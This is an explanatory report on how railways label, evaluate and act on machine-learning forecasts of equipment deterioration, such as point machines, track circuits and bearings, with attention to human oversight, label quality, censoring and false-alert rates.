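# Human oversight of machine-learning health forecasts in railway maintenance

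## What is a machine-learning health forecast, and who acts on it in a railway?

Railway maintenance keeps track, signals, power supplies and trains fit for service. A national network has far more equipment than its staff can watch, so railways fit sensors to some of it and send the readings to people elsewhere. Engineers call this remote condition monitoring. By 2006 Network Rail, which owns Britain's rail infrastructure, had 3,000 such systems covering 30 types of asset, according to Dadashi's Nottingham doctoral thesis, *Human factors of future rail intelligent infrastructure* (2012). Traditionally, these systems compare each reading with a threshold and produce an alert when the reading reaches it. Engineers now also train machine-learning models on past readings and use them to make health forecasts.

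A health forecast is a model's estimate of an asset's future condition. It can be a class such as "deteriorating", a score, a probability of failure within some period, or the asset's remaining life. People then decide whether to inspect, repair, slow the trains or wait. Human oversight here means that people have enough information, time and authority to check the system's output, override it or act on it.

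### One point machine, from reading to record

A point machine is the motor that moves the blades of a track switch to direct trains onto one route or another. When one fails, delays can spread quickly to other lines.

*Performance Degradation Assessment for Electrical Machines Based on SOM and Hybrid DHMM* (2018) describes the electrical monitoring of one model, the Siemens S700K. A relay marks the start and end of each movement. In between, sensors sample current and voltage 25 times a second. A collector converts these readings into power (voltage times current times the cosine of the phase angle between them) and sends the result to a monitoring computer. A six-second movement would produce a curve of 150 values.

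In a healthy curve, power jumps as the blade starts to move, stays level while it travels and jumps again when it reaches its final position. Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) found this shape on three types of machine in *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*. Obstacles, friction, power-supply trouble and misaligned parts distort it. Ci and colleagues, who work for the rail supplier Alstom, argue that fixed thresholds often detect such distortions poorly. They trained a model on laboratory movements whose deterioration labels named the type of fault. A deterioration label is a category, such as "healthy" or "critical", attached to an asset or to a stretch of its data.

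For each new movement, the model gives a fault class and a confidence level. Ci and colleagues ran it on 58,407 movements by 28 machines on a working metro, recorded over 121 days. It classed 178 of them, about three in a thousand, as obstacle or friction, and experts confirmed every one as a genuine anomaly. These are a supplier's own results, and the experts' confirmation covers only the movements the model picked out, so the number of missed faults, for which staff get no alert in time to act, is unknown. For the same reason, Ci and colleagues left the rate of missed faults blank for a second group of machines in service.

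The confidence level comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses a separate set of labelled cases to decide how many candidate faults to list. At a 90% setting, the list will include the true fault in at least 90% of cases over many predictions. Ci and colleagues warn against reading the figure as the chance that a particular diagnosis is right. But they also say that 95% on "obstacle" lets a maintainer act with high confidence in that diagnosis, which is likely to encourage that reading.

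A rule then turns some outputs into alerts, which are messages telling staff that a reading or forecast has met a set condition, such as a score above 0.8. Someone has to triage each alert, judging whether it is real, how urgent it is and who should go. In the British control rooms that Dadashi describes, a maintenance technician replays the machine's recorded behaviour up to the moment of failure. The replay often does not identify the cause, so the technician sends a team to the track and warns the signaller about delays.

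The team receives its instructions in a work order, and the work has to fit the hours when the track is free. In Singapore, engineers get three hours a night, according to Computer Weekly's *SMRT taps AI and analytics to predict rail faults* (2026). The team inspects the machine and may clean, adjust or replace it. A machine that is replaced can be out of circulation for a long time while it is repaired. In The Straits Times' *New SBS Transit maintenance services aim to cut repair times*, the Singapore operator SBS Transit said repairs took six months on average when machines went overseas, compared with a week or two at its new local workshop.

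The last step is to record the result. If the team finds no defect, the entry reads "no fault found", which is ambiguous. The alert may have been a false alarm, meaning that the machine neither had the fault nor was developing it, or the fault may have been real but intermittent or too slight to see. Managers use these records to decide which machines to investigate more widely, and engineers may use them to label the next round of training data.

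### Four ways to decide when to do the work

Health forecasts are used in predictive maintenance, one of several maintenance policies. In reactive maintenance, staff repair an asset after it fails, and in scheduled maintenance they service it at set intervals of time or mileage. *A Survey of AI-Enabled Predictive Maintenance for Railway Infrastructure* (Bris-Peñalver, Verdecia-Peña and Alonso, 2026) reports that staff at Adif, the Spanish infrastructure manager, inspect and clean track circuits (the electrical circuits that detect trains) every six or twelve months, regardless of their condition. Some of that work is done on equipment that does not need it.

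Condition-based maintenance schedules work according to the asset's current condition, as shown by inspections or sensors. Predictive maintenance adds an estimate of how that condition will change. For a point machine, a condition-based rule might trigger a visit once peak power passes a set value, while a predictive rule might trigger one when a model estimates that peak power will pass that value within a month. The railway hopes the earlier alert will give it enough lead time, which is the time between an alert and the failure it forecasts, to send a crew on a quiet night instead of during the morning peak.

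The boundary between the two is loose in practice. The European terminology standard, EN 13306, classes condition-based work as a kind of preventive maintenance, and many writers use "predictive" for any system with continuous sensing. The Alstom model, for example, identifies a fault that is already distorting the power curve of a machine that still works, but it does not predict when the machine will fail. Its output is a forecast only on the assumption that such anomalies tend to grow into failures, which is reasonable but was not measured in that study. *Degradation Detection Method for Railway Point Machines* (2018) similarly assumes that a machine usually passes through a series of degradation states before it fails, and sorts power data into those states.

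Predictive maintenance is still the least common of the four. Bris-Peñalver and colleagues judge that existing practice is largely reactive or depends on limited rule-based diagnostics. *Toward Smart Railway Infrastructure Predictive and Optimised Maintenance* (Kazemi, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of digital twins, virtual copies of an asset that sensors keep up to date. Most of them were conceptual or at pilot scale, with little validation in real operation.

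### Alarms about the present, forecasts about the future

An alarm is an alert that calls for a prompt response, usually to something that is happening now. Singapore's metro, for example, uses hot-axle-box detectors to measure the temperature of the housing around a wheel's bearings. These are wayside detectors, which are trackside devices that measure passing trains. On the morning of 25 September 2024, a sensor registered 118°C on a train, against a usual 30 to 65°C, and a carriage partly derailed after the axle box fell out, according to The Straits Times' *MRT axle box system installed on all lines by end-2030*. Staff who receive such a reading can take the train out of service and examine the axle box.

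Singapore's Land Transport Authority also plans to put microphones beside some lines and use predictive analytics to detect early damage to bearings. The system may flag a train whose bearings are running at a normal temperature, and someone at the depot will then have to decide whether to open up a bearing that seems fine.

Most of what researchers know about how railway staff handle alerts comes from alarms that staff can check. When Dadashi began the thesis, Network Rail had no working version of "intelligent infrastructure", its plan to combine sensor data and predict failures. Dadashi therefore studied the nearest existing work, alarm handling in an electrical control room, where operators look after the power supply to the track. When an alarm there signals the loss of a high-voltage feed, operators can look for the cause by restoring power to one location at a time and ruling out each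 one that recharges successfully. Staff have no such test for a forecast about a point machine.

The substitution has some support, since most of the people Dadashi interviewed expected alarm handling and fault finding to stay much the same in principle under the new system. But that system did not yet exist, and a forecast changes at least two things about the task. First, waiting becomes a reasonable choice, because the machine still works. Second, feedback gets much worse. If a crew greases a machine and it keeps working, nobody finds out whether it would otherwise have failed, so staff have little chance to learn how often the forecasts are right.

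Studies of threshold alarms can therefore show where staff look for information and how they cope with many messages at once. They provide much weaker evidence about how a technician weighs a 30% chance of failure within a month, or how trust in a model changes over a year of such decisions.

### Who decides what

Dadashi identified three groups of future users from 20 interviews held between November 2009 and January 2010. Most interviewees were managers, engineers and system developers, and only one worked in a maintenance control centre. The roles are best read as an informed plan for how the work would be divided.

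Operators in local control rooms respond first. They decide whether an alert needs immediate action and arrange a temporary remedy that keeps trains running. To do this, they need to know which asset is affected, the likely cause, and what else is happening nearby, such as trains in the section or crews at work.

Track workers go to the asset. They need to know its exact location and the suspected fault, and they report the condition they find. During a repair, a technician with live readings can tell the crew whether an adjustment has worked.

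Strategic analysts work centrally and more slowly. They use diagnostic reports from the control rooms to decide on speed restrictions, maintenance regimes and future plans, so a single alert is of little use to them. In *A framework to support human factors of automation in railway intelligent infrastructure*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues contrast the local engineer, who may need only the critical diagnosis for an asset about to fail, with a central planner, who uses weeks, months or years of data to rank renewals.

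Job titles and the division of work vary. In most of the British maintenance control centres that Dadashi describes, one person noticed the fault, guided the crew and kept the record. The detailed fieldwork covered only control rooms, but Dadashi expected the new systems to change the work of track staff far more. Track staff, whom the evidence covers least, may therefore be the group that forecasts affect most.

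### From data to intelligence

Because these groups need different things from the same sensor, Dadashi divided the processing of a reading into four levels. Data are uninterpreted facts. Information relates facts to one another, perhaps as cause and effect. Knowledge comes from a person or program reasoning about that information. Intelligence, in the thesis's sense, puts the asset and its problem in the context of the whole working railway, so that someone can choose a course of action.

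The levels correspond to ISO 13374, an international standard for condition-monitoring systems that divides their processing into six stages. The examples below apply the scheme to an imagined point machine.

| Level | Stages in ISO 13374 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and information | Data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection | Power readings; a curve that differs from this machine's normal one |
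| Knowledge | Health assessment | The difference fits friction |
| Intelligence | Prognosis assessment, advice generation | Failure is likely within weeks; send a crew on Tuesday night, when the line is closed anyway |

On this scale, the Alstom model reaches health assessment. The last row requires facts that no sensor on the machine supplies: the timetable, the other jobs waiting that night, and how much trouble a failure at this junction would cause. Even the step up to knowledge can be hard. The manager of Network Rail's project told Dadashi he was surprised that some fluctuations of resistance in a point machine's current are normal. An expert recognises these fluctuations, but a simple threshold might produce an alert each time.

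Dadashi tested the scheme with seven electrical control operators, who had 28 years of experience on average. They worked through a simulated loss of high-voltage supply and then sorted the facts they had used into three groups, with data and information combined in one group. They mostly put the time of the failure in the lowest group, the fault history and any work in the area in the middle one, and the relationships between power feeders in the highest. The operators largely agreed, though in some cases they could not clearly separate the groups. This is modest support for the scheme, because the test involved few people and a single scenario, which concerned an alarm rather than a forecast.

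### What railways are running in 2026

Several systems that their owners describe as AI for maintenance produce results closer to inspection findings than forecasts. Indian Railways is testing machine-vision units that photograph moving freight trains and issue an alert when a part is hanging, loose or missing. Six units were on trial, with four more agreed (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The alert concerns an existing defect that a person can inspect once the train has stopped. The news report does not identify who receives the alert or who has the authority to stop the train.

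Swiss Federal Railways uses two diagnostic trains that film and measure the track at up to 120 km/h. *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (Le News, 2026) reports that they cover about 2,000 km a month and find as many as 1,500 defects, most of them minor. The railway began experimenting with AI about ten years ago, but the early versions made too many errors. The current system recognises particular defects in particular parts of the track and would not detect a damaged overhead-line mast, for example. Inspectors still look for everything else, and crews still do the repairs.

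Jarvis, used by the Singapore operator SMRT, is closer to a health forecast. It combines maintenance records, sensor readings and the histories of individual assets. Maintenance teams question it through a chatbot, and engineers decide what to do with the answers. The teams can ask when a piece of equipment may fail, according to Tamil Murasu's *ரயில் தாமதத்தைக் குறைத்து தரத்தை மேம்படுத்த ‘ஏஐ’ உதவிநாடும் எஸ்எம்ஆர்டி*. SMRT's chief executive, Ngien Hoon Ping, told Computer Weekly that Jarvis also uses a fault report to locate the exact point machine, so that technicians can go straight there the same night.

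Sources differ on how far along Jarvis is. The Straits Times' *What it takes to engineer an ‘uneventful’ train ride for commuters* (2026), an article labelled as branded content, says it was "rolled out" in January 2026. In April Oracle (2026), which supplies the cloud and database services, called it a pilot project, and Tamil Murasu reported that it had about 50 trial users and was some years from full use. Computer Weekly mentions about 50 engineers, but some of them are analysing data or writing code for the system, which is a different job from acting on its forecasts. The claims of faster repairs and better reliability come from SMRT and Oracle, and Computer Weekly's article does not say how many forecasts the system made or how many of them inspections confirmed.

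## How is a deterioration label made, and what does it tell the person who reads it?

A railway has to define a correct forecast before it can count how many were correct, and that definition depends on its labels. Engineers can attach a label such as "deteriorating" to past data to train a model, and a screen can later show the same word to a technician next to the name of a machine. The word can follow a different rule in each place. In training, it might mean "this machine failed within the next 14 days", while on the screen it might mean "the model's score is above 0.6". A technician who sees only the word cannot tell which rule produced it or how often that rule is wrong.

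The evidence on labels comes mostly from engineers who built models and tested them on laboratory data or old records. Bearing inspections add some direct railway evidence. The same record-keeping problems have occurred in data centres, wind farms and road fleets. None of these studies measured how railway staff read the labels.

### Four ways to make a training label

The simplest way to make a deterioration label is to put a limit on a measurement, for example by calling a bearing "critical" above a set temperature. Anyone can check such a label, but it misses faults that do not change that measurement. The Acoustical Society of America's *Mitigating Train Derailments Through Proactive Condition Monitoring of Rolling Stock* describes a test in which a bearing's vibration exceeded the limit for healthy bearings after 730 hours. Its temperature stayed normal throughout, so a temperature limit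 would have labelled it healthy, but engineers took the bearing apart and found severe damage.

Limits also transfer badly between sites. Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues note in *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) that a track circuit's normal signal depends on its location and configuration, so engineers would have to set the limits for each stretch of track by hand.

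Another way is to start from a recorded failure and count back. If a point machine failed on 30 June, an engineer might label 16 to 29 June "deteriorating" and everything earlier "healthy". Nobody has to inspect the machine, but the 14 days are a guess. If friction had been building up since 20 May, 27 days of it go into the training data as healthy. If a stone jammed the blade on 30 June, the machine was healthy for all 14 days labelled "deteriorating". *Two Birds with One Network* (2018) describes the trade-off in choosing the window: a short one leaves little time for maintenance, while a long one makes the predictions worse because it assumes a slow decline that may not have happened.

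Li, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Adaptive Multiple Kernel Learning for Failure Prediction of Railway Points*, used three and a half years of records for 350 sets of points on the Sydney Trains network. Failures occurred on only about 0.9% of days. Because so few positive cases would have made the model worse, and because the timetable repeats weekly, they labelled a whole week "failure" if the points failed at any time during it. This gave 3,900 failure weeks out of 58,833, or 6.6%, which made the label about seven times as common even though the points themselves had not changed.

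They also had to define a failure. They included brief failures that cleared without causing a significant incident, and excluded those that workers had triggered while testing the equipment. Given one week with a failure and one without, the model would rank the failure week higher about 73% of the time. A planner who receives its output learns that a failure may come next week, but not on which day.

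A very high score can also come from how the labels are used in the test. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso et al., 2022) reports that the Porto metro's operator wanted at least two hours' warning, enough to take a train off the line safely. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez et al., 2025) uses readings from the unit that supplies a train's compressed air and labels the two hours before each failure as failure. Its best model reached 99.62% accuracy on a dataset of 606,424 readings.

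Those readings contain only three failures. The failure label also covers the time when each leak was already under way, which in one case was nearly three days. A model that missed every reading in the three warning periods would still have scored about 96%. The reported figure is higher, so the model recognised most of the warning readings. But García-Méndez and colleagues trained it on each reading's label before testing it on the next, so after the first few readings in a warning period, it had learned from their labels that this pattern meant failure. In service, nobody would know those labels until the train had failed.

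Counting back also depends on a correct date in the maintenance log. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) lists the errors found in a vehicle fleet's records from 2021 to 2024, including empty component fields, tests of the monitoring system logged as repairs, and end dates that do not fit the vehicle's signals. If engineers count back from a wrong date, every label in the window moves with it.

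In expert annotation, people who know the equipment look at a signal or a part and name its condition. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists common sources of error: simple mistakes, overlapping classes and annotators without the necessary expertise. Deterioration adds a harder problem. Mukherjee and colleagues report that early anomalies in track circuits look almost the same as healthy signals, so an expert working from the signal cannot label the period in which a forecast would be most useful. It is also hard to label track as healthy. Ma, Flanigan and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-Based Indirect Structural Health Monitoring of Rail Infrastructure*, consider it infeasible to certify long stretches as completely free of small defects.

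Labels taken from written records can also be more precise than the records justify. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) used a language model to turn work orders into structured labels, and 470 of 800 sampled records passed a check on every field. In one rejected case, an alarm and an improvement after replacement supported the label "generator bearing defect", but the model chose a particular kind of metal fatigue.

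The last method needs no failure records. A model learns what normal data look like and gives each new reading an anomaly score for how unusual it is. Engineers then divide the scores into bands, perhaps "healthy" below 0.3, "deteriorating" from 0.3 to 0.7 and "critical" above that. The typical error is to treat an unusual reading as a sign of deterioration, when cold weather or a newly fitted motor can also produce a high score. A score of 0.7 also has no fixed relation to the time left before failure.

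Ma and colleagues tested this weakness on artificial signals resembling those from sensors on a moving train. They made the signals harder in eight stages and compared five models by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they added short bursts of high-frequency noise, similar to noise that is common on real trains, every model's score fell by 0.12 to 0.16. Their own model fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

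### Five forms of output

A model's output can reach a planner in several forms, whatever labels the model learned from. The table gives examples for one hypothetical point machine.

| Form | Example | What a planner can use it for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | "Friction" | Choosing a crew and tools | How soon the machine may fail |
| Health score | 62 out of 100 | Ranking this machine against others | What 62 means in days or failures |
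| Failure probability | 30% within 30 days | Weighing the cost of a visit against the cost of a failure | Which part is at fault |
| Remaining life | 40 days | Choosing a date for the work | How far out the 40 days could be |
| Conformal prediction set | "Friction or obstacle", at a 90% setting | Preparing for more than one fault | How likely each fault is, and when the machine may fail |

A health score can contain a lot of human judgement that its reader doesn't see. Ejlali, Arian and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Hybrid Machine Learning Models to Assign Health Score to Railcar Fleets*, built one for a North American fleet of about 11,000 railcars. Separate models estimate the probability that each of four components will fail. Engineers weight each component by importance, and the score is the sum of each weight times its probability. Despite the name, a higher score means a car in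 worse condition. Suppose one car has a 10% chance of failure in a component with weight 5, another has a 50% chance in a component with weight 1, and their other components add nothing. Both cars score 0.5, although they need different decisions.

The probabilities behind that score were only moderately good at separating cars that failed from cars that did not. The best model for each component had an area under the ROC curve between 0.61 and 0.80. The models' training label recorded only whether the component failed after January 2019, so a component that failed that February received the same label as one that failed in December.

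A failure probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If a model gives 200 machines a 30% chance of failing within a month, about 60 should fail. If only 20 do, the figure should have been nearer 10%, and a planner who trusted it sent out too many crews. Calibration alone is not enough. If 5% of machines fail each month, a model that gives every machine a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the planner decide which ones to visit.

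Remaining life also depends on a choice of end point, although it sounds the most precise of the five labels. *Joint Prediction of Remaining Useful Life and Failure Type of Train Wheelsets* (2021) counted a wheelset's life as ending at the "bad order" that diagnosed it as faulty, which may come well before the wheelset would have broken. The study also left out lives shorter than 60 days or longer than 180. A model trained on those records has no examples of a wheelset with three weeks left at the start, so an estimate of three weeks at that point goes beyond its data.

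Suppose engineers using conformal prediction hold back 99 labelled movements from the model's training data. For each one, they subtract the model's score for the true class from 1 to get an error. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 0.75. For a new movement, they list as possible answers all classes with an error of 0.75 or less, which means a score of at least 0.25. If the model gives friction 0.50, obstacle 0.30, healthy 0.15 and power supply 0.05, the list is "friction or obstacle".

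The method works because a new movement from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true class is on the list. But this guarantee holds only if new movements resemble the 99, and laboratory movements may not resemble those on a working line. The 90% is also an average over all movements, so if 97 in every 100 are healthy, a model that always lists "healthy" alone will meet it and never identify a fault.

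Suppose a screen shows only the word "deteriorating" for two machines. One has a 90% chance of failing within 60 days, and the other has a 30% chance of failing within three days. The first is very likely to fail but can probably wait for a planned closure of the line. The second will probably survive the three days, but if it serves a busy junction, someone may need to attend to it tonight. The label gives the planner no basis for treating them differently. User tests are needed to show whether staff make better decisions when the screen also shows the period and the probability.

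### What Alstom's tests measured

In three papers published in 2025, Alstom engineers created the training faults themselves, on equipment or in software. Because they knew which fault they had introduced, experts did not have to guess at labels from old data. But the labels describe artificial faults, which may look different from those that develop on a railway.

For the point-machine paper, Ci and colleagues tested one machine of each of two types on a bench. They recorded 1,110 movements over nine days on the first machine and 1,133 over eight days on the second. Both datasets had healthy, obstacle and power-supply classes, but only the first had a friction class and only the second had a misalignment class. They trained the models on 80% of the movements in each class and tested them on the rest. Every test movement therefore came from the same machine as the training movements and was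 recorded within days of them.

Ci and colleagues claim a precision above 99.99%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true, so the claim means that fewer than one alert in 10,000 is false. The two test sets held about 222 and 227 movements, of which roughly 151 and 174 were faults. When a test produces no errors in *n* alerts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 151 alerts that is 2%. Both test sets and every movement that experts confirmed in service add up to only about 524 alerts, so the error rate could still be almost 0.6%. Supporting the claim would take about 30,000 alerts without an error.

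The reported miss rate has a similar problem. For the first machine type it is 0.12% on the test bench, but missing just one of 151 faults would give a rate of 0.66%. Ci and colleagues must have used some other count, which they do not explain.

The results from service are more persuasive, though they cover less than the main claim. Experts confirmed 178 anomalies on one metro, and Ci and colleagues also applied the same model to 17 machines of a third type, which it had not been trained on. It classed 21 of 13,119 movements as obstacles, and an expert confirmed all 21. This is reasonable evidence that the model can identify odd movements on unfamiliar machines. However, Ci and colleagues do not report that the experts judged the curves without knowing the model's output.

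Mukherjee and colleagues studied track circuits that use continuous variable current modulation, in which a transmitter in the middle of a section sends a signal in both directions. They produced ten kinds of failure in a laboratory, including worn contacts and broken rails, with one experiment for each. They cut each recording into thousands of overlapping windows and trained a neural network to identify the failure, which it did correctly about 99.3% of the time. They also used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible failures for each window. At a 99% confidence level, the sets contained 1.06 failures on average, so the network nearly always gave a single answer.

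The thousands of windows come from ten recordings, so they represent only ten faults, and a second broken rail might produce a different signal. The accuracy figure also covers only the ten failure types, in equal numbers. It measures how well the network distinguishes one fault from another, but not how often it would label a healthy circuit faulty, which is the error that sends a crew out unnecessarily.

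Mukherjee and colleagues report that, in one example, the network identified the failure 0.83% of the way from the first sign of trouble to complete failure, while a conventional method identified it at 59%. They acknowledge that a fault they created in minutes could take months to develop on a real line, and that its stages might progress at different speeds. They expect this to affect the estimate of remaining time but not the diagnosis. The diagnosis may be affected too, because a time window that captures a clear slope in the laboratory could capture a nearly flat line when the same change takes months.

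The third paper went further and generated its faults in software. López, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics*, studied another type of track circuit, whose voltage is normally 19 to 21 volts when the track is free. Following an expert's instructions, they wrote a program to imitate three anomalies. To imitate an interrupted contact, for example, the program keeps the voltage below normal after a train has passed. They generated 2,800 examples of each anomaly, trained a classifier on 70% of them and reached 99.4% precision on the rest. This mainly shows that the classifier could recover the rules the engineers had put into the program.

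López and colleagues also state that the method correctly classified every case from ten real track circuits, but their results section does not give the number of cases. They want to identify the failing component, but each class covers several components. A "bad contact" could be in a terminal box, a transformer, a resistor or elsewhere, so the crew would still have to look for it.

The three papers did not study operators. Experts and maintainers helped confirm some outputs, but none of the papers measured whether staff who saw a class and a confidence level made better decisions than staff who did not.

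### How staff responses become training data

Once a model is in use, the staff who respond to its alerts start producing the next set of labels. Nalbantov, Todorov and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems*, describe a simple version of this for X-ray scanners at border crossings. Specialists in a monitoring centre accept each alert or mark it as a false alarm, and the false-alarm marks go into retraining. Nalbantov and colleagues say this improves the models over time, but it will do so only if the marks are right. When a specialist dismisses a real fault from a desk, the next model learns to treat that pattern as healthy.

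If nobody then inspects such cases, the mistake can last. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) examines systems that never receive data on some outcomes because of their own decisions. A lender that refuses an applicant, for example, never finds out whether that person would have repaid. The problem arises when the lender records that the applicant would have defaulted and never checks. A railway does the same if it records every dismissed alert as a healthy asset.

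Repairs also produce ambiguous labels. A crew may clean, adjust and lubricate a point machine in one visit, and when it works again, nobody knows which action fixed it. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes the same difficulty in data centres, where technicians reseat several parts at once. Its solution is to predict the repair action instead of the underlying fault. This is practical when the aim is to get equipment working, but the model learns what technicians usually do, including any habit of replacing working parts.

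*Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (Tod, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model used at the Belgian operator SNCB to diagnose incidents that delay a train by at least six minutes. The model uses the event codes that the train sent around the time of the incident to suggest one of 12 causes, such as doors, brakes or traction. The suggestion reaches technicians' phones, tablets or laptops within seconds. The technicians' own diagnosis, made after the train reaches a workshop, can take days to arrive.

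The technicians' diagnosis serves as the training label, and Tod and colleagues warn that a large and varied crew introduces many biases into the labels. When the model's suggestion differs from the technician's diagnosis, a designated expert looks at what the technician relied on, decides which was wrong, and corrects the label if necessary. Engineers can then retrain the model on the corrected records. On incidents outside the training data, the model scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of suggestions that are right with the share of cases found. It did much worse on rare causes. One fleet had about one traction incident a year, which was too few for the model to learn from.

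This system is unusual because it is in real use, but it diagnoses past incidents rather than forecasting new ones. If the crew's diagnosis matches the model's and both are wrong, no expert reviews the case, and the error goes back into training as a confirmed case. Technicians can see the model's suggestion before they make their diagnosis, so some of the agreement may come from technicians following it. Tod and colleagues ask how to keep technicians confident in the system without "blindly" trusting it, and leave the answer to future work. A railway could reduce the problem by having experts also review a random sample of agreed cases, and by asking some technicians for a diagnosis before they see the suggestion.

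### When a repair hides the answer

An SNCB expert can examine a fault that has occurred, but when a crew replaces a motor because of a forecast, no one can find out whether it would have failed.

Inspecting the old part helps, but a "no fault found" result is not conclusive. The share of alerts that inspections confirm varies widely. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *Hot Wheels*, a sensor maker's page, reports that Amsted Rail found no defect in nearly 40% of the bearings that railways removed after hot-box alerts between 2001 and 2007. MxV Rail (2023), an American rail research organisation, reports that about 97% of the bearings identified by an acoustic detector had a defect serious enough for a workshop to reject them. The comparison is rough because the detectors and inspections differed. Even a bearing that a workshop would reject might have run for months longer.

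Normal inspections also miss some defects. Railway Age's *Using Technology to Improve Bearing Reconditioning* describes a scan of 192 bearing cups, the outer rings in which the rollers run. The scan found signs of cracks in seven cups that had shown none in the usual workshop check. If a model had been trained on the workshop's records, those seven cups would have been labelled healthy.

Replacing parts early also distorts estimates of remaining life. Suppose two of five machines fail, one after three months and the other after five, and the railway replaces the other three at six months, while they still work. The two that failed lasted four months on average. But the five machines worked for 26 months in total, so their average life was at least 5.2 months. Statisticians call the three unfinished lives censored, because they know only a lower limit for each. *Data Driven Block Replacement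 Scheduling* (2026) points out that long-lived machines are the most likely to be censored, so a railway that counts only failures will replace machines too often. *RULSurv* (2024) also warns that ignoring censored lives can bias forecasts of remaining life.

The usual correction, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, keeps each machine in the count until the day of its removal. At each failure, it calculates what share of the machines still in the count has failed. This works well when machines are replaced on a fixed schedule, but less well when staff act on forecasts, because the method assumes that removal is unrelated to condition, and staff remove the machines that seem closest to failing.

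Removing machines early also gives a model less to learn from. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) treats a set of shortened records as equivalent to a smaller number of complete ones. If only 20% of the useful information about wear appears in the first 70% of a machine's life, 100 machines removed at that point provide about as much information as 20 that ran until they failed. They may provide even less for predicting the date of failure.

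In an invented example, a model produces 100 alerts. Crews repair confirmed defects in 15 cases and replace parts with no visible defect in 25. They do no work in the other 60, and 6 of those machines fail. The railway therefore knows of 21 true alerts, the 15 defects and the 6 failures. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 21% if none of the 25 replaced parts would have failed and 46% if all of them would have. The railway cannot tell from its records where in that range the actual precision lies.

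Leaving out the 25 gives 21 true alerts out of 75, or 28%, but that figure is reliable only if the replaced machines were like the rest. Crews probably replaced them because something seemed worse about them. The lower figure also depends on counting every confirmed defect as a true alert. If the forecast was "failure within a month", some of the 15 might have lasted longer, and only the 6 machines that nobody repaired are certain successes.

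### Finding out what the part would have done

The most direct remedy is to examine the parts that crews remove. In the invented case, suppose a workshop dismantles all 25, finds hidden defects in 8 and rules them out in the other 17. Counting defects as before, precision is then a single figure, 29%, instead of a range. To find out whether a defect would have grown, the workshop can keep the part running. Engineers ran the seven suspect bearing cups and eight others on a test rig for up to 240,000 miles, opening the bearings for inspection every 60,000. Testing every part this way would be far too expensive, but testing a random sample would show how often "no fault found" is correct.

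Tracking individual parts can expose faults that come and go. The Rail Delivery Group's *Fleet Management Good Practice Guide* (2019), written for British train fleets, notes that the effect of "no fault found" on service is hard to measure because of how the industry collects and stores its data. It recommends tagging parts that repeatedly come back with no fault found, so that staff can identify the ones causing trouble. A part that has passed three workshop tests but been linked to failures on three different trains is probably faulty.

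According to the Rail Delivery Group, Bombardier's Central Rivers depot accepts no more than two "no fault found" results for the same defect, and then keeps the train until someone finds something relevant. This forces a proper investigation, but it may also tempt a tired team to blame the first worn part they see, which would replace an accurate "unknown" with a false label.

A crew might replace a motor because it felt stiff, because they were following an alert, or because they were already on site with a spare. A work order would record all three as "motor replaced", but only the first reason independently supports the forecast. A useful record would have separate entries for the alert, what the crew observed, what they did and why, and would allow "not known" as an answer. Engineers could then leave doubtful cases out of training, or give them less weight, instead of labelling every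 replacement as a failure and every untouched machine as healthy.

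## Why are so many alerts false when faults are rare, and where should the threshold sit?

Even if a railway fixed every problem with its labels, most of its alerts could still be false. Healthy machines far outnumber deteriorating ones, so even a tiny error rate among the healthy ones can produce more false alarms than there are faults to find. A calculation for a hypothetical network shows the size of this effect. Evidence from real railways is more limited, and most of it comes from American detectors that compare a bearing's temperature or sound with a fixed threshold, not from machine-learning forecasts.

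### From the base rate to the share of true alerts

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, depends on three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of assets that are developing the fault. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those assets that produce an alert. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of healthy assets that produce one. True alerts therefore make up *sp* of all assets and false alerts *f*(1 − *p*), which gives:

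positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If a model with 90% sensitivity assesses 10,000 point machines once a day and five are developing a fault, it gives an average of 4.5 true alerts a day. The false alerts come from the other 9,995 machines.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
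| 0.1% | about 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 4.5 | 82% |

Better sensitivity would hardly increase the share of alerts that are true. If the model caught all five faults and its false-positive rate stayed at 1%, that share would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

A machine flagged by even the worst model in the table is about 86 times as likely to be developing a fault as one picked at random, but a crew following that model's alerts would find no fault on 22 visits out of 23. If engineers tested the same model on 500 faulty and 500 healthy machines, it would give 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, so they could report that 99% of its alerts were true.

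*Acoustic Detection of Railcar Roller Bearing Defects* (2001), from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, describes a test of a prototype acoustic detector, which listens for damaged bearings. In July 1999, engineers ran an eight-car train past the detector. They had fitted the cars with both good bearings and bearings with specific defects. At a moderate threshold, a computer model picked out about 40% of the defects serious enough to condemn a bearing on an average pass, and FRA put false selections at 5%. Lower thresholds caught more defects but had a much higher false rate.

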